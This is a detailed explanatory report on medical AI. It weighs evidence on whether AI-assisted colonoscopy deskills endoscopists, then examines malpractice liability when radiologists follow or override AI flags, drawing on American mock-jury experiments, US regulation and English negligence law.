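The experiments on mammograms and chest X-rays measured how clinicians act when they can see an AI's output. Regular use of AI might also make clinicians worse at working without it, an effect usually called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy clinics in Poland. After the clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than before, but it is not clear that the AI caused the drop.

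### Searching the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. Some countries offer colonoscopy as the first screening test. Others start with a stool test and offer colonoscopy only to people who test positive. The endoscopist can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, during the same examination, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it.

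The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, gives the current target as more than 35%. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer or die of it.

Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a growth. The endoscopist decides whether it is one and whether to remove it. Unlike a mammogram, the video depends on how the endoscopist moves the camera. If the endoscopist withdraws it too fast or doesn't look behind a fold, the software can't mark a growth that never came into view.

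### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial and then used it on some days but not others. They compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-off days in the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations each centre did after introducing AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

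| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. After the team adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (95% interval 11% to 47%).

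These patients were having diagnostic or follow-up examinations, not screening, where detection rates are usually higher. The fall was confined to less advanced growths. Endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063, against 0.062 before) and eight cancers, against six before. Both were rare, so the study could have missed a real decline, but it contains no direct evidence that endoscopists overlooked more of the most dangerous growths.

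### Other explanations for the fall

On 1 January 2022, soon after the AI arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Endoscopists may have hurried, although their total workload may not have risen if these patients replaced people who would have come for screening. The team could not check whether endoscopists hurried because it had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera.

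The waiting-list patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The analysis adjusted for age only as under 60 or not, and for the reason for the examination only as alarm symptoms or not. The reason was unknown for 37% of patients.

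The results with AI on are a further reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20%. A similar increase would have taken the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate with AI was 25.3%. A change in the patients, or a general decline in how carefully endoscopists searched, would lower detection both with and without AI, as happened here. The result cannot show which of these occurred, but loss of unaided skill alone does not explain it.

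The fall was also very uneven. The "after" figures below are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Centre | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest starting detection rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because a rate that is unusually high partly by luck tends to be lower the next time. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose drop could be due to chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall, which is odd if AI generally erodes skill.

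The possibility that endoscopists chose which patients got AI is a weaker objection. The schedule switched the software on and off automatically, so they could not save it for difficult cases. But this protects against selection only in comparisons within the second period. The fall in detection appears when the second period is compared with the first, and nobody randomised patients between the two.

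Budzyń and colleagues reply that the larger share of men should have raised detection, and that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change by themselves in a few months. The second argument also counts against deskilling, because if skills built over decades are that stable, a few months of part-time AI use is unlikely to have destroyed much of them. A change in attention or effort on days without AI is more plausible. According to the Czech news article *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* (Centrum.cz), Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether doctors saw less or examined patients differently. The team also did not check whether the fall in detection was reversible.

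The journal published several letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that trials must now establish whether the effect is real.

### Results from Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a larger Norwegian study that found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis. (A polyp is any growth on the lining, whether or not it is an adenoma.)

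| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced group's gain while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the odds of finding such a polyp after the AI was switched off were between 24% lower and 12% higher than at the start. This range excludes the 31% drop estimated in Poland.

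However, the two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians found no more with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. For the less experienced, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed more polyps of that size.

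The conditions in a Japanese study were closer to those in the Polish one, because its endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre with AI in half of its rooms. Endoscopists whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the centre introduced AI improved in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. This is evidence against a lasting decline, although gains from three years of practice could have hidden one. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that developers of the AI were on the study team.

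The Japanese data raised a different worry, that endoscopists may miss cancers while the AI is on. In two groups of 2,356 examinations, endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the AI's boxes distract endoscopists by marking trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues point out that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and attribute the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. Their explanation seems more likely, because a few boxes would probably not make an endoscopist overlook a 2 cm tumour, but only a randomised comparison could rule out distraction.

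The concern for trainees is different, because they may never acquire the unaided skill. The little evidence available is encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and included only six people.

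### Detection while the AI is on

Randomised trials generally show that AI raises detection while it is running. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which the adenoma detection rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. The gain can disappear where endoscopists already find many adenomas. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* summarises a trial of 1,373 people, three-quarters of whom had come for primary screening, in which the rate was 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without. AI did help endoscopists in that trial find more sessile serrated lesions (in 9.0% of examinations, against 6.0% without AI). These flat growths are easy to overlook and can also become cancerous.

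If deskilling is real, some trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI. In many of them, the same endoscopists work with AI for some patients and without it for others, so exposure to AI may have lowered their unaided results. The Polish figures show how this could happen. In the second period, detection was higher with AI than without it (25.3% against 22.4%, a gap that could be due to chance), but both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced.

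A trial can avoid this problem by comparing endoscopists who have AI with those who do not. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) describes a study that compared American veterans' hospitals in this way. It found higher detection where AI was available, so deskilling cannot explain the whole benefit.

### Why guideline bodies hesitate

Finding more adenomas is worthwhile only if it prevents cancer, and many of the extra ones are tiny. An American Gastroenterological Association panel estimated that AI would prevent 11 cancers and two deaths per 10,000 people, according to Los Angeles Times' *AGA Guideline Paradox*. The panel considered the evidence very uncertain and recommended neither for nor against AI. Centrum.cz reports that the Czech gastroenterology society does not accept AI as a standard part of diagnostic colonoscopy and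 considers it better suited to research and to training beginners. Pedersen and colleagues would also prioritize trainees and early-career doctors, because they were the ones who benefited in Norway.

The drawbacks of using AI are easier to measure than the benefits. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that AI adds only nine seconds to withdrawing the camera but leads endoscopists to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Each removal creates laboratory work and causes the patient some worry.

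GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of American health records, the rate of interval cancers with AI was nearly half that of earlier practice. This may supply the missing evidence on cancer, but it warrants the same caution as the Polish result because patients and clinics may have changed between the two periods.

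### Measuring whether the skill lasts

An endoscopist can reject a false alarm by looking closely at the area the AI has boxed. But when the AI misses a growth, the endoscopist can find it only by searching unaided. Supervising the AI therefore depends on being able to find growths without it. Endoscopists also need this ability when the system breaks down or when they move to a clinic without one.

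Van de Sande and colleagues argue that it is not necessarily harmful for clinicians to practise a task less once a reliable tool does it, as long as hospitals preserve the skills clinicians need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend tracking detection separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation.

Separate tracking is sensible, but it would be slow to reveal a decline in any one doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from each period. The Polish endoscopists averaged 76 examinations each across both periods combined. Hospitals would have to pool their doctors' results, which could hide a serious decline in one or two doctors.

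A test on recorded video would be quicker. Every endoscopist would search the same recordings for growths already known to be there, including some the AI had missed, so differences between patients could not affect the result. They would repeat the test each year with new recordings of similar difficulty. The test would show whether doctors still notice growths on the screen, but not whether they still move the camera carefully enough to bring them into view.

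Recordings of real unaided examinations could help with that. A hospital could run the detection software on them afterwards and have an expert check what it marked. Visible growths that the endoscopist missed would point to a loss of attention or recognition. If the endoscopist found fewer growths but missed no more visible ones, the likelier causes would be poorer inspection or a change in the patients. Software that rates the inspection could help distinguish between those two causes. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes a system that assesses the quality of a colonoscopy from its video.

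None of these measurements would prove that AI had caused a decline. That requires a trial that randomly assigns some endoscopists to use AI and others to continue without it. The trial would test both groups without AI at the start, after several months, and again after the first group stops using it. A change such as the suspension of Poland's screening programme would affect both groups. The trial would also need to record withdrawal times and the reason for each examination, which were missing or incomplete in the Polish data.

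If AI helps a particular endoscopist, patients examined on days when it is off are more likely to have an adenoma missed. This is a reason to use video tests and simulation for most practice without AI, especially for less experienced doctors, who gained the most from AI in Norway.

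## United States: malpractice law and the mock-jury experiments

Suppose a woman in the United States has a screening mammogram. An AI scores the image as low risk, and the one radiologist who reads it sees nothing wrong. A year later she finds a lump, and it is cancer. Now suppose instead that the AI had marked the spot where the tumour later appeared, but the radiologist judged the mark a false alarm and cleared her.

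The woman's injury and the radiologist's decision are the same in both versions, but her legal position differs. If the AI scored the image as low risk, she can argue that both the radiologist and the software made a mistake. If the AI flagged the image, the software was right, and its flag becomes evidence against the radiologist.

### Suing the radiologist

To win a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Each side usually hires its own medical experts, and a jury decides whom to believe.

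The duty is rarely in doubt, so most of the argument is about breach. American courts traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with what other doctors customarily do. Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Under either test, the later cancer does not prove that the radiologist was negligent, because the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time of the screen. The patient needs an expert to testify that a competent radiologist would have recalled her based on that image. That expert will know where the tumour appeared, which makes a faint sign much easier to see.

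The AI's mark helps her here because it shows that software detected something at that spot before anyone knew the outcome. But it does not prove that a competent radiologist would have acted on the mark, because software also marks many healthy breasts.

She must then show that the delay harmed her. If the tumour grew slowly, a diagnosis a year earlier might have led to the same treatment and the same chance of survival. Some states allow damages for a reduced chance of survival, while others require proof that she would probably have avoided the harm. In either version, the AI's output is little help in showing that the delay harmed her.

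### Suing the hospital or the developer

A hospital is liable for the negligence of its own staff, but many American radiologists work for separate practices. To hold the hospital liable for one of these radiologists, the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the radiologist as part of its staff.

She can also accuse the hospital of its own negligence, for example by buying a system without testing it on local patients, or by giving radiologists too little time to consider its marks. It would be difficult to prove that this negligence caused the missed cancer. If the radiologist could see the AI's score from the start, nobody knows what the decision would have been without it, and the hospital can argue that the cancer would have been missed anyway.

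| Defendant | If the AI scored the image as low risk | If the AI flagged it and the radiologist overrode the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | A competent reader would have recalled her | The same, with the AI's mark as evidence that there was something to see |
| Hospital | It employs the radiologist, or chose or ran the system carelessly | It employs the radiologist, or gave too little time or training for judging flags |
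| Developer | The system was defective, and a sound one would have led to a recall | Very little, because the AI was right |

A patient's claim against the developer is hard to win even when the AI missed the cancer. Even a sound system misses some cancers, so one miss does not prove a defect. The patient would need further evidence, such as a known weakness in detecting cancer in dense breasts that the developer had not disclosed. American courts have also not settled whether software is a product under product liability law.

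The radiologist's role gives the developer another defence. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a drug or device usually meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician, not the patient. The developer can also argue that the radiologist read the image independently and sent the woman home because of that reading, not the score. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, notes that traditional doctrine places liability on clinicians, and that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to establish what caused an error.

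FDA clearance gives most developers of imaging AI only limited protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding process, blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. Most imaging AI has instead gone through a lighter process, 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court held that this process does not generally block such claims. A developer can still show the jury its clearance as evidence that the system was reasonably safe.

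The software may also have changed by the time of the trial. Kamthan and Ianchulev (2026), in *AI in Ophthalmology*, describe plans that, once the FDA approves them, let a developer make specified changes to an algorithm without a new submission. The patient therefore needs to know which version scored her image and how that version performed, and the developer holds most of this information.

Contracts can also shift the cost. A developer may cap what it will pay the hospital, disclaim warranties, or require the hospital to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues. These terms do not stop the patient from suing the developer, but they may leave the hospital paying for the developer's mistake. The maker of LumineticsCore has promised to accept liability for its autonomous system, which is unusual.

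Public opinion also favours developers. Bettelheim (2026), in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, cites a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article in which Johns Hopkins researchers noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Experts told Axios that there are few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Tacconelli and colleagues say that there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. The best evidence on what juries might do therefore comes from experiments.

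### Accepting or rejecting the AI's advice

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher ratings implied less liability.

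The results are easiest to read by the dose that the physician actually gave:

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Participants rated the physician 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose given, whether or not that dose was standard. They rated the physician 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. They therefore gave nearly twice as much weight to the AI's advice as to medical custom. They also rated a physician who gave the nonstandard dose on the AI's advice slightly higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. Legal scholars had expected the reverse, warning that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would be more exposed to lawsuits because malpractice law favours standard care.

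Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished the survey, most of them for failing comprehension questions. This left groups of 284 to 401 people. If the groups started at equal size, one lost about 45% of its members and another 22%. Uneven losses can distort a randomised comparison, but the team reports that the results held when it included everyone.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults and 1,358 German adults. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The table gives the average number of points by which each factor raised the rating, calculated from the published means. (The paper prints one of the German physicians' means as 60.07 on a seven-point scale, which must be 6.07.)

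| Participants | AI had recommended the dose | Dose was standard |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| American adults, 2023 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the American pattern was the same as before, but the effect of the AI's support had shrunk by about two-thirds. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as AI became more common. The wording of the question changed slightly between the two studies, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a physician deciding today how much legal protection to expect from following AI advice should give more weight to the smaller, newer figure.

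The German physicians judged their fictional colleague more leniently than the American adults did, by about two-thirds of a point, but they were no less influenced by the AI. This suggests that replacing jurors with medical experts would not remove the disadvantage a physician faces for rejecting the AI's advice. However, the physicians all came from four academic hospitals, and few may have had as much courtroom experience as a regular expert witness.

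The chemotherapy case in the experiment is very different from a missed cancer in screening mammography, because there was an agreed standard dose, whereas experts would dispute whether a mammogram called for a recall. The experiment also could not include a physician who was right to reject the AI, because jurors only see cases in which the override ended badly and the patient had an injury to sue over.

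### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested cases much closer to the missed mammogram. Members of the public read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a CT scan. The abnormality was either a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient.

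Each participant read one of five versions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist used AI, which either detected or missed the abnormality. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung-cancer case. In both cases, participants were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed it. The radiologist's mistake and its consequences were the same either way, so the difference came from the AI's output.

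Jurors have some reason to care whether the AI found the bleed. If it did, there was something on the scan to find, and the radiologist had a reason to look again. But the AI's success on one scan doesn't show how often it raises false alarms. Fewer jurors found against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, which suggests that some of those who didn't know it had assumed the AI's flags were usually right.

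A lawyer in a screening case would have to choose carefully which error rate to quote. In the opening example of 10,000 people, the test had a specificity of 95%, but only about one in ten of its flags was right. A juror could easily take the specificity to mean that 95% of flags are right, so the patient's lawyer would want to quote it. The radiologist's lawyer would want to quote the one-in-ten figure.

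The PRAIM warnings are a closer match to the overridden flag, and about one in 11 of them led to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist who dismissed such a warning could tell the jury that most warnings were false, but the patient's lawyer could reply that one in 11 is more than ten times the usual risk in screening. Giving the jury an accurate error rate would therefore inform its decision without always helping the radiologist's defense.

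The figures would favour the defence more clearly if the AI had scored the mammogram as low risk. In the same example, only six of 9,449 clearances were wrong, so the radiologist could argue that the AI gave no reason to doubt the reading. But a hospital pays a radiologist to search the image, so the rarity of missed cancers does not excuse a poor search.

### Reading the scan before and after the AI

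Bernstein's team then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. The study appeared in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026, with co-authors from Penn State and Seton Hall University School of Law, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

In one experiment, 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The patient seemed to be having a stroke, and because the radiologist reported the scan as clear, doctors gave a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's output.

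If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error puts that 22-point gap between about 11 and 33 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The result is also a little strange, because the second reading changed nothing for the patient. Participants were judging how careful the radiologist had been, as jurors in a negligence case are supposed to do. But a hospital could adopt double reading for the legal protection without making fewer mistakes. In the X-ray experiment on recording an answer first, participants still became less accurate when the AI's feedback was wrong.

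Bettelheim asks whether doctors can find the time for a second look. In screening, this depends on when the AI's output appears. A radiologist who had to reread every mammogram would lose much of the time that AI saves. PRAIM's safety net required a second look only when the AI disagreed with a radiologist's decision to clear a mammogram, which happened in fewer than one in 100 examinations. That arrangement resembles the before-and-after reading in the experiment but takes a small fraction of the extra time.

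The protection may not apply in the case of the woman whose mammogram the AI scored as low risk. The experiment tested only a case in which the AI had detected the bleed, and AJMC notes that it is unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

### How much the experiments predict

Participants read a short description of the case alone instead of sitting through a trial. They didn't see the scan, hear experts disagree or deliberate with other jurors. Tobia and colleagues note that a real jury would normally hear one expert who favoured following the AI's advice and one who opposed it. A good defence expert might persuade jurors that most radiologists would have dismissed the same mark.

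Individual opinions also do not translate directly into verdicts. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from people like those in the *Nature Health* study, about 95% of them would begin with a majority for the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and about 47% when the radiologist had read it twice. The 22-point gap in individual opinions would become a gap of nearly 50 points in initial jury majorities, which discussion could then widen or narrow.

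Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. The experiments still matter for those claims, because both sides negotiate based on what they think a jury would do. An insurer that expects jurors to punish a radiologist for overriding the AI might pay more to avoid a trial, even if the radiologist had good reasons.

The experiments also begin with an injured patient, but a clinician's total legal risk depends on how often a decision causes harm as well as on how a jury would judge it. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that a physician who is very confident the AI is wrong may still be safer rejecting its advice, because without an injury there would be no lawsuit.

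### Which errors the law discourages

AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases over 30 years. Diagnostic errors featured in 71.3% of the radiology claims, compared with 27.6% of those in other specialties, and the average payment in recent radiology cases was $344,197. More than 52% of breast imaging specialists in a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout* named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

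A radiologist worried about being sued is safest recalling any woman the AI flags. If she is healthy, a few days of anxiety and some extra tests rarely lead to a lawsuit. If the radiologist clears her and she has cancer, the flag is on record and could be used as evidence. Because nobody sues over a correct override, being right to clear her brings the radiologist no legal benefit.

The law encourages recall whenever either the radiologist or the AI flags an image as suspicious. A radiologist who sees something suspicious on an image that the AI scored as low risk can recall the woman with almost no legal risk. Bernstein warned of this pressure to recall, telling Axios that "defensive medicine" could lead clinicians to order more scans and examinations.

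In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the AI's warnings. If they had accepted them all out of caution, and the consensus conference had still removed about half, roughly 580 more women would have been recalled, an increase of 5% to 6%. Some of them might have had cancer. In a programme without a consensus conference, as is usual in the United States, the increase could be twice as large.

The other, less visible danger is that radiologists will have slightly less reason to search images the AI has scored as low risk if jurors are more forgiving when the AI made the same mistake. In the British mammogram experiment, readers recalled far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see its output than when they worked alone.

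A simple economic model shows how small the difference in treatment needs to be. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, considers a physician who can either quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis or make a full diagnosis independently. Quick confirmation is right 90% of the time and a full diagnosis 95%. Each error causes a loss of 2,000, of which the physician bears a share *s*, and the full diagnosis costs the physician an extra 60 in effort. It reduces the chance of an error by five percentage points, so it is worth the effort to the physician only if

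*s* × 2,000 × 0.05 > 60

This means that the physician must bear more than 60% of the loss. Xiao assumes that the share is the same for both kinds of diagnosis. The mock-jury results suggest that it might not be. Let *f* be the share after an error made by following the AI, and *d* the share after an error made independently. The physician then chooses the full diagnosis only if

200*f* − 100*d* > 60

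If both shares are 70%, the left side is 70 and the physician makes the full diagnosis. If the share for following the AI falls to 60%, the left side falls to 50 and the physician confirms the AI's answer instead, which doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%.

These numbers are all assumptions, and the result depends on the physician being more accurate when working independently. In the glaucoma and chest X-ray experiments, the AI was more accurate than most clinicians. Where that is true, legal pressure to follow the AI could reduce errors overall. But the pressure is the same whether the AI is accurate or not, unless jurors learn how accurate it is.

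The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants to change the incentive by law. On 9 November 2026, its House of Delegates adopted a policy calling for laws to protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or not to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also says in the policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient.

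Protection for overrides would let radiologists dismiss false alarms with less fear. But protection without exceptions would also cover a radiologist who dismissed an obvious tumour without looking properly. The injured woman could have nobody to sue, because the AI had correctly marked the tumour and so was not defective. A narrower law could protect only clinicians who had examined the marked area and recorded a reason for overriding the AI. The AMA also wants companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, according to Bettelheim. Disclosure would give juries the error rates that made a difference in Bernstein's experiment.

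In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework for AI that performs clinical functions with some independence. It recommends assigning accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. By that standard, a developer that knew its system missed many cancers in dense breasts would carry more of the blame than the radiologist if the system gave such a cancer a low score. The framework is not binding, and a court would still apply the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

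### Duties on clinicians and hospitals

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. In a 2024 statement on AI, it held physicians responsible for how they use the technology. It expects them to be able to explain why they followed an AI's recommendation, and to document the reason if they departed from it. The statement is guidance to the boards, not a law, but a patient's lawyer could use it to argue that an override without a recorded reason fell below the standard of care.

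A short note could matter a great deal for the radiologist who dismissed the mark on the woman's mammogram. Writing "Seen, unchanged since last year's image" shows that the radiologist looked at the mark and had a reason to dismiss it, while clicking "reject" shows only that the radiologist knew about it. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images, so the mark may stay on record without the radiologist's reason for dismissing it.

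A 2024 federal civil-rights regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, also applies to health providers that receive federal funds, which include most hospitals. They had until 1 May 2025 to begin making reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This requirement fits screening software imperfectly, because a system that analyses only the pixels of a mammogram may have none of these inputs and still miss more cancers in one ethnic group than another. The regulation's general ban on discrimination still applies to such a system, but a hospital that checks only the list of inputs would not find the problem.

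The FDA regulates the software itself, with exemptions. Kamthan and Ianchulev explain that a program is exempt if it only displays medical data and lets the clinician understand the basis of its output and make the decision. They contrast such programs with software that detects or classifies disease, citing draft FDA guidance from 2025. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software but not software intended to analyse a medical image, so leaving the final decision to a radiologist is not enough to exempt a program that analyses screening images.

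Some states have added their own rules. Texas SB 1188, which took effect on 1 September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis within the scope of their licence if they review the records created with it according to standards set by the Texas Medical Board. The law does not require an independent reading. A radiologist could therefore comply by reviewing an AI-generated report without first searching the mammogram unaided, and could miss the same cancer the AI missed.

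The Texas law also requires practitioners to tell patients that they use AI for diagnosis. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a student article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues for a similar duty under the law of informed consent. Courts in some states already require doctors to tell patients what a reasonable patient would consider important, and the article argues that this includes any meaningful part AI played in a diagnosis. The duty it proposes would not require doctors to explain how the software works or to let patients refuse it.

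Disclosure would matter most to the woman whose mammogram the AI scored as low risk. Nothing on her image would show that software had been involved. Unless someone told her, she would have no reason to ask for the score, the version of the software or the hospital's tests of it, and she might sue only the radiologist.

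## United Kingdom and European Union: whether diagnostic software counts as a product

If the woman whose radiologist missed a breast cancer had attended an NHS clinic in England, a judge would decide her claim without a jury. The NHS trust, the public body that runs the hospital, would be liable for the mistake, and the radiologist would be very unlikely to pay her anything. Whether the software's developer might also have to pay depends largely on whether the law treats software as a product. British law makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products even if they took every care, but this rule probably excludes software supplied on its own. New European Union rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

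### Who pays when an NHS radiologist is negligent

The woman would sue the trust, which is vicariously liable for the radiologist as its employee. The damages would come from the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, a state indemnity scheme to which trusts contribute. Taxpayers ultimately bear this cost, as Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims and complaints, points out in *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law could leave NHS and doctors* (2026). Clinicians in private practice have to arrange their own insurance or indemnity.

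The state scheme protects an NHS radiologist who misses a cancer from paying damages personally, but not from professional discipline. The General Medical Council can restrict or end a doctor's practice, and an employer can take its own action.

The woman must still prove that the reading was negligent and that it harmed her. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, a case about missed abnormalities in cervical screening reported in 2000, the judge first decided what the slides showed, then whether a competent screener could have treated them as normal. An AI's mark on the mammogram would help the woman more with the first question than the second.

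If the AI scored the image as low risk, the trust might argue that the radiologist reasonably relied on it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a claim fails if the clinician was reasonable in relying on a wrong output. The patient would then have to consider suing the developer or supplier. A breast radiologist would struggle to use this defence, because the trust pays radiologists to search the image themselves. A nurse could use it more easily if the trust had told them to act on a retinal screening result and had never trained them to read the photograph.

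The taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published its view of how existing law applies to AI. The statement does not bind the courts. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the taskforce concludes that an AI cannot itself be liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI negligently.

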